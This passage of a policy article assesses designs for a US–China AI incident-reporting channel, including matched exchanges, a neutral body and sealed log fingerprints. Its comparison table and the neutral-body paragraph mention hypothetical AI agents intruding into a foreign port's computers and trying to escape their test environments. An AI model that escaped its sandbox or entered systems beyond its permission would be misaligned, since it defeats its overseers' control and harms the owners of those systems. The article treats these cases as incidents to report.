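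Testing practices, which Bessent hoped to discuss in November, fit this design. Lee and Hedlin describe a framework from the developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia that sorts models into three groups. A company can publish green models completely, but it releases yellow models in stages and holds back red models for review. Officials could compare such rules without discussing any accident. But general advice can be too vague to change what engineers do, and a rule means little without an explanation of the failure behind it.

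In a matched exchange, each side would hand over a comparable report at the same time, so neither would have to go first and each would know what it was getting in return. The obstacle is agreeing on what is comparable. If the United States had 30 serious cases to offer and China admitted to five, a one-for-one exchange would leave 25 unshared. Either side could also save up trivial cases to trade for important ones. A victim cannot wait for the other government to find a matching incident, so this design suits a yearly review, like the meetings at which the American and Chinese militaries discuss close encounters.

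A neutral body could hold both countries' reports, as NASA does for pilots. It would need experts whom both sides accept, and hackers from other countries would want its files. It also couldn't hide which state sent a report if it had only two members. If it announced that members had reported 12 escapes, and the United States had sent nine of them, the United States would know that China had sent three. With ten members, each state would know only the combined total for the other nine.

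The American government would probably refuse to join an international reporting body with authority over its members. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed dialogue in September but said it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. A network of national reporting bodies, like the one that links the American and Chinese aviation systems, might be easier to accept because it has no such authority.

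More modestly, a neutral body could hold sealed evidence. After an incident, the laboratory would make a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them, and give the body only the code. If the two governments later disagreed, the laboratory could release the logs, and anyone could check them against the code. The code reveals nothing about the model, but it also cannot show that the logs were accurate when the laboratory sealed them.

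The table applies the four designs to the port case, the near miss and a case of misuse by outsiders.

| Event | Notice of effects abroad | Defensive lessons | Matched exchange | Neutral body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American agent enters a Chinese port's computers | Best suited, because it is fast | Useful after the repair | Too slow | Could hold a fingerprint of the logs |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment and fails | Not covered | Best suited, without details of the agent | Possible if both sides have a case | Possible if enough states take part |
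| Criminals use a downloaded model against hospitals in both countries | Covered if the trigger includes misuse | Useful to hospitals in both | Little need to match, since both are victims | Could combine the evidence |

Misuse by criminals may be the easiest subject to begin with, because neither government is accusing the other. In September, Bessent listed non-state actors among the risks on which he wanted common protocols. The subject would be harder if the criminals used an American or Chinese model, since the victims' government might blame the model's developer.

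### Would the two governments use the channel?

Supporters expect little at first. Sisson thinks a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET told VOA that the realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system. Chan thinks Trump has more freedom to approve such talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead, but Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

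Sceptics mostly doubt that the channel will work when someone needs it. After American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thinks the AI channel is easily achievable as a confidence-building measure, but he told The Straits Times that the question is whether the two sides will use it effectively. He also expects companies in both countries to keep competing as hard as before.

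Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes the related argument that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless their agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up. That description fits the channel in late November, when the governments had agreed that it should exist but had not told the public who would answer.

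Competition also makes the talks harder. On 20 November Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards and, in the same news conference, that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, argues that any cooperation is complicated because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He thinks the relationship may not allow much more than September's limited results.

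The sceptics are probably right about full technical accounts and near misses, because sharing them has serious drawbacks and neither side can see what the other holds back. Their case against short notices of intrusions abroad is weaker. A government that wants to avoid retaliation has a selfish reason to send those to a rival, even if it expects the rivalry to continue. Triolo thinks that a channel could remain useful when tension is high, but that its survival would depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

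Officials could test the channel with incidents that are already public. If Washington sent Beijing a short notice about the Hugging Face intrusion, Washington would reveal no new capability and would learn who answers and how long they take.
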